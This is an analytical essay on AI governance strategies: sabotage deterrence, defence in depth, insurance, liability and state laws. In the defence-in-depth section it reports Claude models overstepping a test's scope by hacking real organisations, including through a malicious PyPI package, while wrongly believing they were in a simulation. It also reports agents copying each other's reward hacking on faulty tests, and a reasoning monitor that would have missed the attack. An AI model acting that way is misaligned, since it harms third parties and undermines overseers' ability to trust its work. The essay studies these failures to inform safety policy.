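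Sabotage might also only delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier version of a model and rebuild damaged facilities. The Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never halted them. Abecassis would therefore place the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Countries would then have to give up some useful AI along with dangerous AI.

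### The compute gap and better algorithms

The United States has far more computing power than China, which makes the first premise more plausible. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's use more energy for the same work.

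If AI systems do the research, a country with more chips can run more researchers. A laboratory limited to Horinger could do only about a fourteenth as much automated research as one using Colossus 2, even if it had stolen the same model. The gap between the two countries may differ from the gap between these two sites. But theft alone would probably not let China keep up during a recursion, so it would have more reason to consider sabotage. The United States, which is ahead, has less reason to threaten sabotage and more to lose from it, so the deterrence would not be fully mutual, despite its name.

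Better algorithms can make a project harder to detect by reducing the number of chips it needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with threefold in the earlier examples. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,800 in two years, too few for satellites to find reliably.

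A hidden site of 2,800 chips would not necessarily bring dominance, though, because a rival with the same algorithms and 100,000 chips would still be well ahead. More efficient algorithms therefore weaken sabotage more as a way to prevent anyone from developing a dangerous ability than as a way to stop one country from pulling far ahead, unless that country keeps a major discovery secret.

Cheaper AI would also bring in more actors. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains that the cost of reproducing an ability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, which gives more actors reason to acquire it. Two superpowers might learn to read each other's warnings, but a dozen countries would find this much harder. Threats between governments also do nothing to deter a terrorist group that can run a model on a few rented chips.

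### The security window

Barnett and Scher add the condition that security at the AI companies must be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to see what a project is doing and interfere with it.

Such a window can exist because an intelligence agency has more money, skill and patience than a criminal gang. But Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, so some companies may not yet be able to keep out even the gangs. AI also gives criminals better tools, as the South Korean bank breaches suggest. As criminals become more capable, the defences needed to stop them will start to keep out some governments too.

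Governments would also find the policy hard to defend. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. An American president would have to explain why companies should leave themselves open to Chinese spies, who could copy a model as well as inspect it. Anthropic is instead strengthening its security, and delayed its next model partly to do so.

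The window is wider for interference than for observation, because a company can lock down its computers and still depend on a large building that everyone can find. A rival that can destroy a data centre but cannot see what runs inside it is more likely to attack by mistake. Agreed inspections could show rivals what is running without exposing the models to theft. Without inspections, the window probably exists today for some companies, but stronger defences and more capable criminals are both narrowing it.

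### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr would do nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Under a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence gathering, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and harden and disperse its data centres. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is also meant to deter conflict by making AI systems and their infrastructure harder to disrupt.

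The disagreement is mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, with no point at which one country could suddenly dominate. If so, a pre-emptive attack would be a reckless response to a gradual problem. But if AI systems that develop better AI can turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, rivals would find it hard to keep a promise not to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a race between hidden and fortified projects would cause panic. Resilience would lower the risk of war, but it would not slow a developer that was losing control of its model. Dispersed data centres would also be harder to inspect under a later treaty.

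So far, governments have behaved more as Mazarr expects. He finds that neither side seems to foresee a sudden and decisive shift in power, and that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, with wide use of AI mattering as much as having the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also says that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

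American officials do talk about winning. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes President Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI wins". It also describes an executive order from November 2025 that compared the government's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this kind of language to alarm rivals. China has publicly responded by holding summits and agreeing to a channel for AI incidents, though covert sabotage could have gone unreported.

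### What the case for sabotage threats assumes

The threat of sabotage works only if governments fear a rival's superintelligence enough to risk a war over it. The compute gap gives China some reason for this fear, but its leaders show little sign of it. That could change quickly if an American company announced that AI was doing all its research.

Rivals must also spot a dangerous project in time and tell it apart from an ordinary one. This is the weakest assumption because, although large data centres are visible, the decisive change may happen in software. Even a developer's public statements can leave outsiders unsure how much of its research is done by AI.

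Sabotage has to do enough damage to change a rival's plans without starting a larger conflict. For now, sabotage could realistically delay a rival's programme because frontier AI depends on a few large sites. Nobody has shown that anything short of open war could stop a superpower's programme for good.

Finally, a state that stops racing under threat must get something in return. If its rival keeps racing, the threatened state would do better to race too and hope to avoid attack. Threats can therefore support an agreement to limit AI, but they are a poor substitute for one.

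Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this strategy as high, the risks of losing control and of lasting oppression as medium, and the risk of misuse as low. The misuse rating is reasonable only while companies can keep their models from criminals and do not release the most dangerous ones openly. The war rating is harder to dispute, because under the strategy two nuclear powers would prepare to attack each other's most valuable industry and would have to decide, perhaps within months and on uncertain evidence, whether to do it.

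## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one?

Every strategy discussed so far depends on at least one assumption that holds poorly, so it would be risky to rely on any of them alone. Safety engineers have the same problem with unreliable equipment, and they respond with defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one failure does not cause disaster. Nuclear operators, for example, try to run a reactor reliably, but they also watch it for faults and prepare for an emergency. The psychologist James Reason compared such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

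Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast defence in depth with the older hope of finding one dependable solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both adopted defence in depth. The proposed layers for AI fall into six groups.

| Layer | What it should do | Who mainly provides it |
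|---|---|---|
| Training | Make the model behave safely | Developer |
| Testing | Find dangerous abilities and behaviour before release | Developer and outside evaluators |
| Monitoring | Spot and block harmful actions while the model runs | Developer and businesses that use the model |
| Security | Keep thieves out and the model in | Developer and cloud companies |
| Incident response | Stop a failure from spreading and fix its cause | Developer and governments |
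| Resilience | Limit the damage when the other layers fail | Governments, infrastructure owners and the public |

Laws and insurance can also act as layers, mostly by making companies maintain the others. The same company provides much of the first five layers, so a rushed release can weaken several of them at once.

### What a shared weakness does to the odds

Suppose that training, testing and monitoring each miss 10 percent of dangerous failures. If they miss different failures at random, the share that gets past all three is

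0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent

Now suppose that one shared weakness defeats all three layers 1 percent of the time, and that each layer still misses 10 percent overall. In the other 99 percent of cases, each layer must then miss

(0.10 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 9.09 percent

and the share that gets past all three is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909³ = 1.07 percent

That is roughly ten times as many failures, even though each layer is as good as before. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several layers. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power supply, and the tsunami it set off flooded most of the backup generators.

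A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce the combined miss rate only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent if it shared the weakness, while halving the shared weakness would reduce the rate to 0.59 percent. A developer can't tell whether its layers share a weakness by testing them one at a time, because each layer misses 10 percent either way. It would have to test them together. In a thousand trials, it could expect one failure to get through all three layers if they were independent, and about eleven if they shared the weakness.

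These figures apply better to accidents than to attacks. A criminal who discovers the shared weakness can use it every time, so the three layers won't stop that person until someone fixes the weakness. The same would be true of a capable AI system that searched for ways around its safeguards.

### Do training methods fail under the same conditions?

Dung and Mai assessed seven ways to make a model safe, mostly through training, against seven conditions under which they might fail. They judged each combination by reasoning from published research and ran no experiments.

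Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones. In the second, another AI does the rating, using principles that people wrote. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- The model becomes far more capable than its supervisors, or does so suddenly.
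- It learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The methods with different weaknesses tend to put developers at a competitive disadvantage. One is Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company in a race has little reason to build it. They suggest that publicly funded projects build it instead.

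Dung and Mai also see promise in combining two cheaper methods. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model linked to traits such as honesty. Dung and Mai think only poor generalisation, the last condition on the list, clearly threatens both methods. But in 2025 they knew of no leading general-purpose model trained by debate.

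The analysis identifies weaknesses that methods may share but not how often those weaknesses would matter, so we can't tell from it whether the 1 percent in the example should be 0.1 or 5. Its summary table and text are also inconsistent about some of the more unusual methods. Dung and Mai left out testing, monitoring and security, so their results are stronger evidence against stacking similar training methods than against defence in depth as a whole.

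### When a test and a model failed together

Four incidents at Anthropic involved several layers of safeguards. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, according to the company's September 2026 assessment. Each model was asked to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on released models.

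Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise covered that company because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, and wrongly decided it was on a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but carried on in most reruns started from earlier points.

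Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. It changed its mind after showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, because they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. When researchers edited the record to make the truth clearer, the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

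The faulty connection and the biased reasoning had different origins, but the layers were less separate than they seemed. Running a model without its safeguards is reasonable if the test is sealed, and telling the models it was sealed gave them a reason to dismiss signs that it wasn't. One false assumption therefore weakened three layers: isolation, safeguards and the models' own restraint.

Biased reasoning could also defeat monitoring. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A monitor that checked only network traffic would not have this weakness.

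Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably right, and it supports having a security layer that does not depend on the model's judgement. The model layer is still unreliable. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. For two newer models the rate was about 30 percent, three times the miss rate in the example above, though the simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour.

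### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Companies can also add a layer by having several AI agents work on a problem or check one another, but this helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they do. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test, which counted as cheating.

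When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw cheating marked as accepted in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Suppose a company gives the same job to three agents and is safe as long as one of them is honest. If they work separately, the chance that all three cheat is

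0.07³ = 0.03 percent

If the first agent's cheat is accepted and the other two see it, the chance is

0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 6.2 percent

That is about 180 times as high, and almost as bad as using a single agent.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it, because the rejected code stayed on view and showed them how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests removing rejected code from the record, but has not tested whether this works.

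Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

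All the problems involved programming with a faulty test, and the first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models from different developers might therefore make the agents more independent, but the choice of model would matter. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Handing the work to a new agent also seems to help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

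### Layers outside the AI companies

Once someone has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model, the only layers of protection left are those that society provides. Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration would strengthen these, for instance with cleaner indoor air and quicker vaccines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, argues that controlling who has a dangerous ability gets harder as the ability gets cheaper, so society must also learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. For a power company worried about hackers, that could mean laws that deter attackers, well-protected control systems and spare equipment.

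Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in AI as Normal Technology in November 2026. They want developers to control and monitor AI systems on the assumption that some will be misaligned, and infrastructure owners to protect likely targets. They think the most neglected part of AI safety is resilience, which reduces the harm when those defences fail.

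Speed complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expected AI to transform the economy over decades because organisations change slowly, which would leave time to adapt. But as AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Those slow institutions also have to build the defences. The essay partly blames a sclerotic federal government for the lack of investment, and adds that politicians find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than measures that affect everyone.

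### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 society's layers of defence had a large, unplanned test. Researchers using AI had found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The flaws were decades old and could let a stranger take control of a server. Security researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) said that AI had made it much easier to turn them into a working attack.

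Several layers failed early. PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, but their foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The maintainers planned to keep the details secret until a fix was ready, but the day before its release, one of the companies that had found the flaws accidentally published a video of the attack. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that tools named after the flaws were scanning the internet more than nine hours before the fix came out on 21 October. Even then, 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions without active support, so many owners had no simple update to install.

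The remaining defences were cruder. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, gave all its customers filters against the known attacks. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services, parts of Wikipedia and the Australian government site that carried the official advice on the flaws all went offline. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

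This is encouraging, but it was partly luck. The attack proved harder to carry out on a live website than in a demonstration, and nobody has separated the effect of that difficulty from the effect of the filters and shutdowns. More break-ins may also come to light, because a fix does not cancel passwords already stolen.

The worst known break-in was a common-cause failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who entered a US government-affiliated network through its firewall. The firewall's management page ran on PHP, so it had the same flaw as the websites. Less than a month later, PHP's developers had to fix another 18 flaws, several of them critical, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. If AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, owners will have to patch their systems again and again.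 But defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and in this case researchers reported the flaws to PHP's developers months before the rush to patch.

### Attacks that are easier than defence

The PHP case seems to strengthen Barnett and Scher's objection to defensive acceleration, which is that a biological weapon is much easier to build than to defend against. A website's owner can install a fix in minutes or switch the site off for a day, but nobody can do either for a population. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived unusually fast, took about eleven months to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genome.

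AI as Normal Technology does not answer Barnett and Scher directly, but its essay on government intervention contains a reply. The danger depends on whether an ability helps attackers or defenders more, and also on how much resilience society builds. An attack can be cheap to attempt and still do limited damage. Suppose that checks on orders for synthetic DNA stop 90 percent of attempts, and that early detection and better ventilation cut the deaths from the rest by 90 percent. The expected deaths per attempt then fall to

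0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

of what they would have been. This is a large gain, but it disappears if AI allows a hundred times as many people to make an attempt. It would also be smaller if a clever attacker chose a pathogen that got past both defences.

The reply therefore justifies spending much more on biological defences, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons and relying on resilience to contain the harm. The case for resilience is much stronger for cyberattacks, because defenders can fix a flaw everywhere once they know of it.

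### What the case for defence in depth assumes

Defence in depth assumes that safeguards mostly fail at different times. This is doubtful for safeguards inside one company, especially when one AI system judges another's work or reasoning, but more plausible for safeguards that different people run by different means. For example, a hospital's paper records will still work if the AI developer's training, tests and monitors have all failed.

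The layers must also be in place when a failure happens. Evaluators remove some of them to measure what a model can do, and many website owners never updated their software. Someone also has to pay for the layers, but much of the benefit of resilience goes to people who did not pay. For example, thousands of companies earned money from PHP, which only a handful of people maintained.

Finally, people need time to notice a failure and must be able to recover from it. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August. A seven-month delay would be more than a third of Gan's 18-month takeoff. Websites recovered from the PHP flaws within days, but a society might not recover from an engineered pandemic or from losing control of a superintelligent system. The earlier layers have to work the first time against those dangers. None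 of the layers would do much to prevent a war between great powers, and a government determined to keep power could switch off the ones it runs.

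## Which approaches support each other, and which get in each other's way?

Strategies can interfere with each other directly, which is a different problem from safeguards sharing a weakness. For example, a state that gives certified developers immunity from lawsuits weakens a threat that might have made them careful. Strategies can also support each other, as when a reporting law gives insurers figures they could not collect themselves.

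### Two earlier comparisons

Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: a Halt; the threat of sabotage; a US National Project, in which the government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide; and Light-Touch, in which private companies carry on with little government involvement. They rate the level of each danger in every scenario.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
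|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, which they say follow mainly from how they describe the scenarios. Among the beliefs behind their work, listed in an appendix, are that alignment is hard, that defences will often fail against biological weapons, and that a long halt is politically and technically possible. They also think it matters little whether America or China builds superintelligence first, because it would probably be misaligned and cause extinction either way. Someone who thought alignment was easy would lower the first rating for the National Project, and might then prefer it to Light-Touch because it limits misuse.

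The table also rates a Halt that already exists. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but the ratings don't include the risk of trying and failing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if private development continues and 5 percent under a working halt. If a failed attempt slowed only the most careful developers, it might raise the chance to 55 percent. With a probability s of success, the attempt reduces the risk only if

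0.05s + 0.55(1 − s) < 0.50

which means that s must be above 10 percent.

Barnett and Scher list a 2024 comparison of three strategies among the previous work most similar to their own. It treats the difficulty of alignment as unknown and compares the strategies at each level of difficulty to find the best one. It also varies how soon "transformative AI" arrives, meaning AI that can fully replace a remote worker. Under the first strategy, cooperative development, several developers build defensive technology under national and international rules. Under the second, strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance takes over development and tries to win the race. The third is a global moratorium.

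| Difficulty of alignment | Within 5 years | In 5 to 20 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

These are judgements too. The comparison assumes that all three strategies could work and that the reader starts out indifferent between them, which it describes as unrealistic. It rates a moratorium as the hardest to bring about, but as more attractive when transformative AI is extremely close (2027, for example), even if alignment is fairly easy.

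Neither comparison rates lawsuits, insurance and state laws separately. Most of them would fall under Light-Touch or cooperative development, but they serve different purposes. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a law can create a duty and leave the details to later rules, while voluntary guidance can explain a practice in detail but carry no penalty.

### Incident reports, insurers and courts

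Cyber insurers knew too little about attacks that companies did not have to report. Schwarcz and Wolff think broader compulsory reporting could have begun twenty years earlier, and that cyber insurance would be stronger if it had, so they welcome the reporting rules in California's SB 53. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It says its other recommendations, including licensed inspectors and a government guarantee for insurers, depend on the database.

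SB 53 will help insurers less than it could, because the confidentiality rules in the text on Counsel Stack give them only anonymous yearly totals. Suppose five developers report ten incidents in a year, and eight of them come from one company. An insurer that sees only the total might assume each developer had two incidents, and so charge the company with eight too little and the other four too much. A plaintiff can ask a court to make a developer hand over its records, but must first know enough about the accident to sue.

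If a state published everything, a company that expected its reports to be used against it in court would report as little as the law allows. The state could instead share reports that name the developer with insurers in confidence. This would help plaintiffs less, but insurers could base each developer's premium on its own record.

### Immunity in exchange for inspection

Lawmakers can offer immunity to encourage companies to accept an inspection they could refuse. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes bills that Fathom was preparing for several states, which would give companies some protection from liability if they opted in to certification in an area such as children's safety. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead give developers immunity in exchange for publishing a technical summary of each model, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers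 to list training data*. The definitions in Office of Senator Lummis' *Rise Act Text* also cover the hidden instructions that steer a model and the guidance for people who rate its answers.

California's Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Immunity also weakens insurance. In an earlier example, an insurer expected to pay $6 million on a $2 billion policy because the chance of disaster was 0.3 percent. If two-thirds of that risk came from misuse, and certification brought immunity for misuse, the insurer would expect to pay $2 million and would have a third as much reason to inspect the developer.

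Limiting immunity to smaller harms, as Dean Ball suggested, would preserve the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe. But it would undermine Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages, which depends on lawsuits over smaller accidents.

Offering developers immunity in exchange for inspection makes sense only if they would otherwise refuse inspection. California may provide some evidence, because it removed the immunity from SB 813 and kept inspection voluntary. If the largest developers hire inspectors anyway, immunity would have made very little difference. Illinois avoids the problem by making audits compulsory.

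### Does insurance delay regulation or prepare for it?

Fire insurance is the best example of preparation. Underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a government adopts them, but CSIS says state and local governments almost always do, partly because insurers consider how strictly each community enforces them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that the threat of government intervention can make private regulation more effective.

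Cyber insurance may have had the opposite effect. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that regulators left data collection to insurers, who then failed at it for more than two decades. CSIS argues instead that Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s into the 2020s but passed only narrow laws, which left insurers as the only regulators that kept pace with the technology. Insurers may have been better than nothing and still have given Congress an excuse to wait, though nobody can know what Congress would have done without them.

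Fire underwriters turned what they learned into public codes, but cyber insurers' lawyers often kept findings secret. A government that made AI insurance compulsory could reduce the risk that insurance will crowd out regulation by requiring insurers to share their inspection results with it.

Insurers might also lobby to reduce the liability they cover, but Trout cites a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had a large influence. Courts tend to award more when the defendant is insured, so insurance can also strengthen liability.

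Insurance combines well with licensed inspectors. A developer that pays for its own inspection may want a lenient inspector, but an insurer loses money if the inspector misses a serious fault. CSIS recommends this pairing, though its sponsor Fathom would benefit from it. However, the insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit.

### One federal law or many state laws?

A federal law could give the government powers that no state has. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN.

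According to Saxena, the three-year freeze on state laws in the June draft would also have covered a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. The freeze would have given Congress a common minimum standard but kept it from seeing what states tried next.

That loss could be large. The ten-year moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would probably have blocked the three state laws that the June draft borrowed from.

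The bills of late 2026 would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. States could keep experimenting, but there would be no uniform rules, which had attracted some supporters to the June draft.

### Security, sabotage and nationalisation

Protecting models from theft supports almost every strategy. It keeps dangerous models away from criminals and preserves the lead that a pact among American companies depends on. The exception is deterrence by sabotage, which a regulator can unintentionally weaken by ordering better security.

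Agreed inspections would ease this conflict. Barnett and Scher expect that a stable sabotage regime might need so much monitoring and cooperation that it would resemble their Off Switch. Until such inspections exist, security is the better choice, because nobody can take back a stolen model and sabotage probably would not stop a superpower for long.

Nationalisation would interfere with more strategies than any other measure. A government project has no customers to lose, and the state laws do not apply to lawful federal activity. Such a project is also largely protected from lawsuits, which leaves liability insurers little to cover. Private contractors might remain liable for some of their work, but officials would make the most important decisions.

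Nationalisation could make a treaty simpler to carry out, because the government would directly control the work it had promised to limit. But the 2024 comparison warns that a national race would destroy much of the trust that a treaty needs. It finds that countries could move from cooperative development to a moratorium or a national race fairly easily, but that leaving a race would be much harder. They could also move from a moratorium to cooperative development, although better chips might cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. A government that is unsure which strategy is right should therefore be slow to nationalise.

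### One strategy or a portfolio?

People who work on AI governance disagree about whether to unite behind one strategy. Unity would prevent allies from undoing each other's work, and some strategies fail if countries only partly adopt them. A moratorium that stopped only the most careful developers could be worse than none. Supporters of a portfolio of strategies reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is or how soon transformative AI will arrive. They would let groups pursue different plans as long as the groups don't seriously undermine one another.

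That condition is important. Suppose one strategy has a 40 percent chance of success if everyone supports it, and that one success is enough. Two strategies that each have a chance p, and that succeed or fail independently, do better only if

1 − (1 − p)² > 0.40

so p must be above about 23 percent. If dividing the effort reduces each strategy's chance to 30 percent, at least one succeeds 51 percent of the time. If they also obstruct each other and the chance drops to 15 percent, the figure is only 28 percent. A shared weakness would make the portfolio look worse still.

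Some of the work that Barnett and Scher consider most important, such as planning for an AI emergency, would be useful in all four of their scenarios. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar case for measurement, arguing that nobody can manage AI development's speed without knowing how fast it is moving. Fathom has an interest in promoting that idea, but people who want to slow down and people who want to race would both need the information.

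The case for a portfolio is strongest for preparations like these. It is weaker once a government has to choose between major strategies that rule each other out, because a country cannot race to superintelligence and take part in a moratorium at the same time. The 2024 comparison suggests agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify changing strategy, which would let groups prepare together even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

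### Slow progress with many small accidents

Suppose superintelligence is still fifteen years away, and AI agents cause five accidents a year that each cost tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits would work fairly well, because companies could afford the damages and appeals courts would have time to settle the law. Insurers would have 50 cases to study after ten years. States could correct their definitions of which models the law covers, and governments could compare inspectors by how often their clients had accidents.

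Accidents would also keep politicians interested. WLRN reports that within about two months of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and announced two more bills. One of those two would produce federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, and the other would permanently ban superintelligence. None of the three has passed, but in a slow world Congress could try again after the next accident.

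The 2024 comparison suggests that liability and voluntary commitments might be enough if progress is gradual and developers are responsible. Gradual progress would also give company pacts and treaties time to develop, though hidden computing would become harder to find as algorithms improved. Threats of sabotage would be less useful because there would be no obvious moment to carry them out.

Most strategies would work better in this case, but not all of them would be reliable. Even after fifty accidents involving escaped agents, insurers and courts would have learned little about a model that helps someone design a pandemic virus.

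### Fast progress without warning

Suppose Gan's 18-month takeoff begins in January 2027 and no accident comes before the catastrophe. Juries would have no chance to award the punitive damages Weil proposes, and ordinary damages would deter developers only up to the point of bankruptcy. Insurers would have no claims to learn from, and a $2 billion policy would exist only if the government or the developers created an insurer within months.

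State officials might receive useful confidential reports during the takeoff, but they could not use the state laws to stop a model. Illinois's audit requirement and California's deadline for inspection criteria would both arrive in January 2028, with six months left. Customers would not have seen a disaster to react to.

Only strategies that people have prepared in advance or can start quickly could still work. A few chief executives could pause training, and companies could rely on isolation and monitoring already in place. The president could use existing powers such as export controls. If Congress had already passed the SAFE AI Act, the government could issue emergency orders under it. The United States and China could halt development together only if they had already built much of the Off Switch, because the first SALT talks alone lasted longer than this takeoff. A rival could delay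 a project by sabotaging it, but would have to detect the danger without an accident to reveal it.

Leaders would have to act on test results or signs that AI was speeding up research, and make large sacrifices before anyone had been hurt. That is harder than responding to a disaster, so agreed triggers would matter most here.

Events in 2026 fit parts of both cases, since progress has been rapid and there have been several warnings. The Hugging Face hack happened in July, and by early December Congress had not passed any of the bills that followed. That delay is already about a quarter of the length of an 18-month takeoff.
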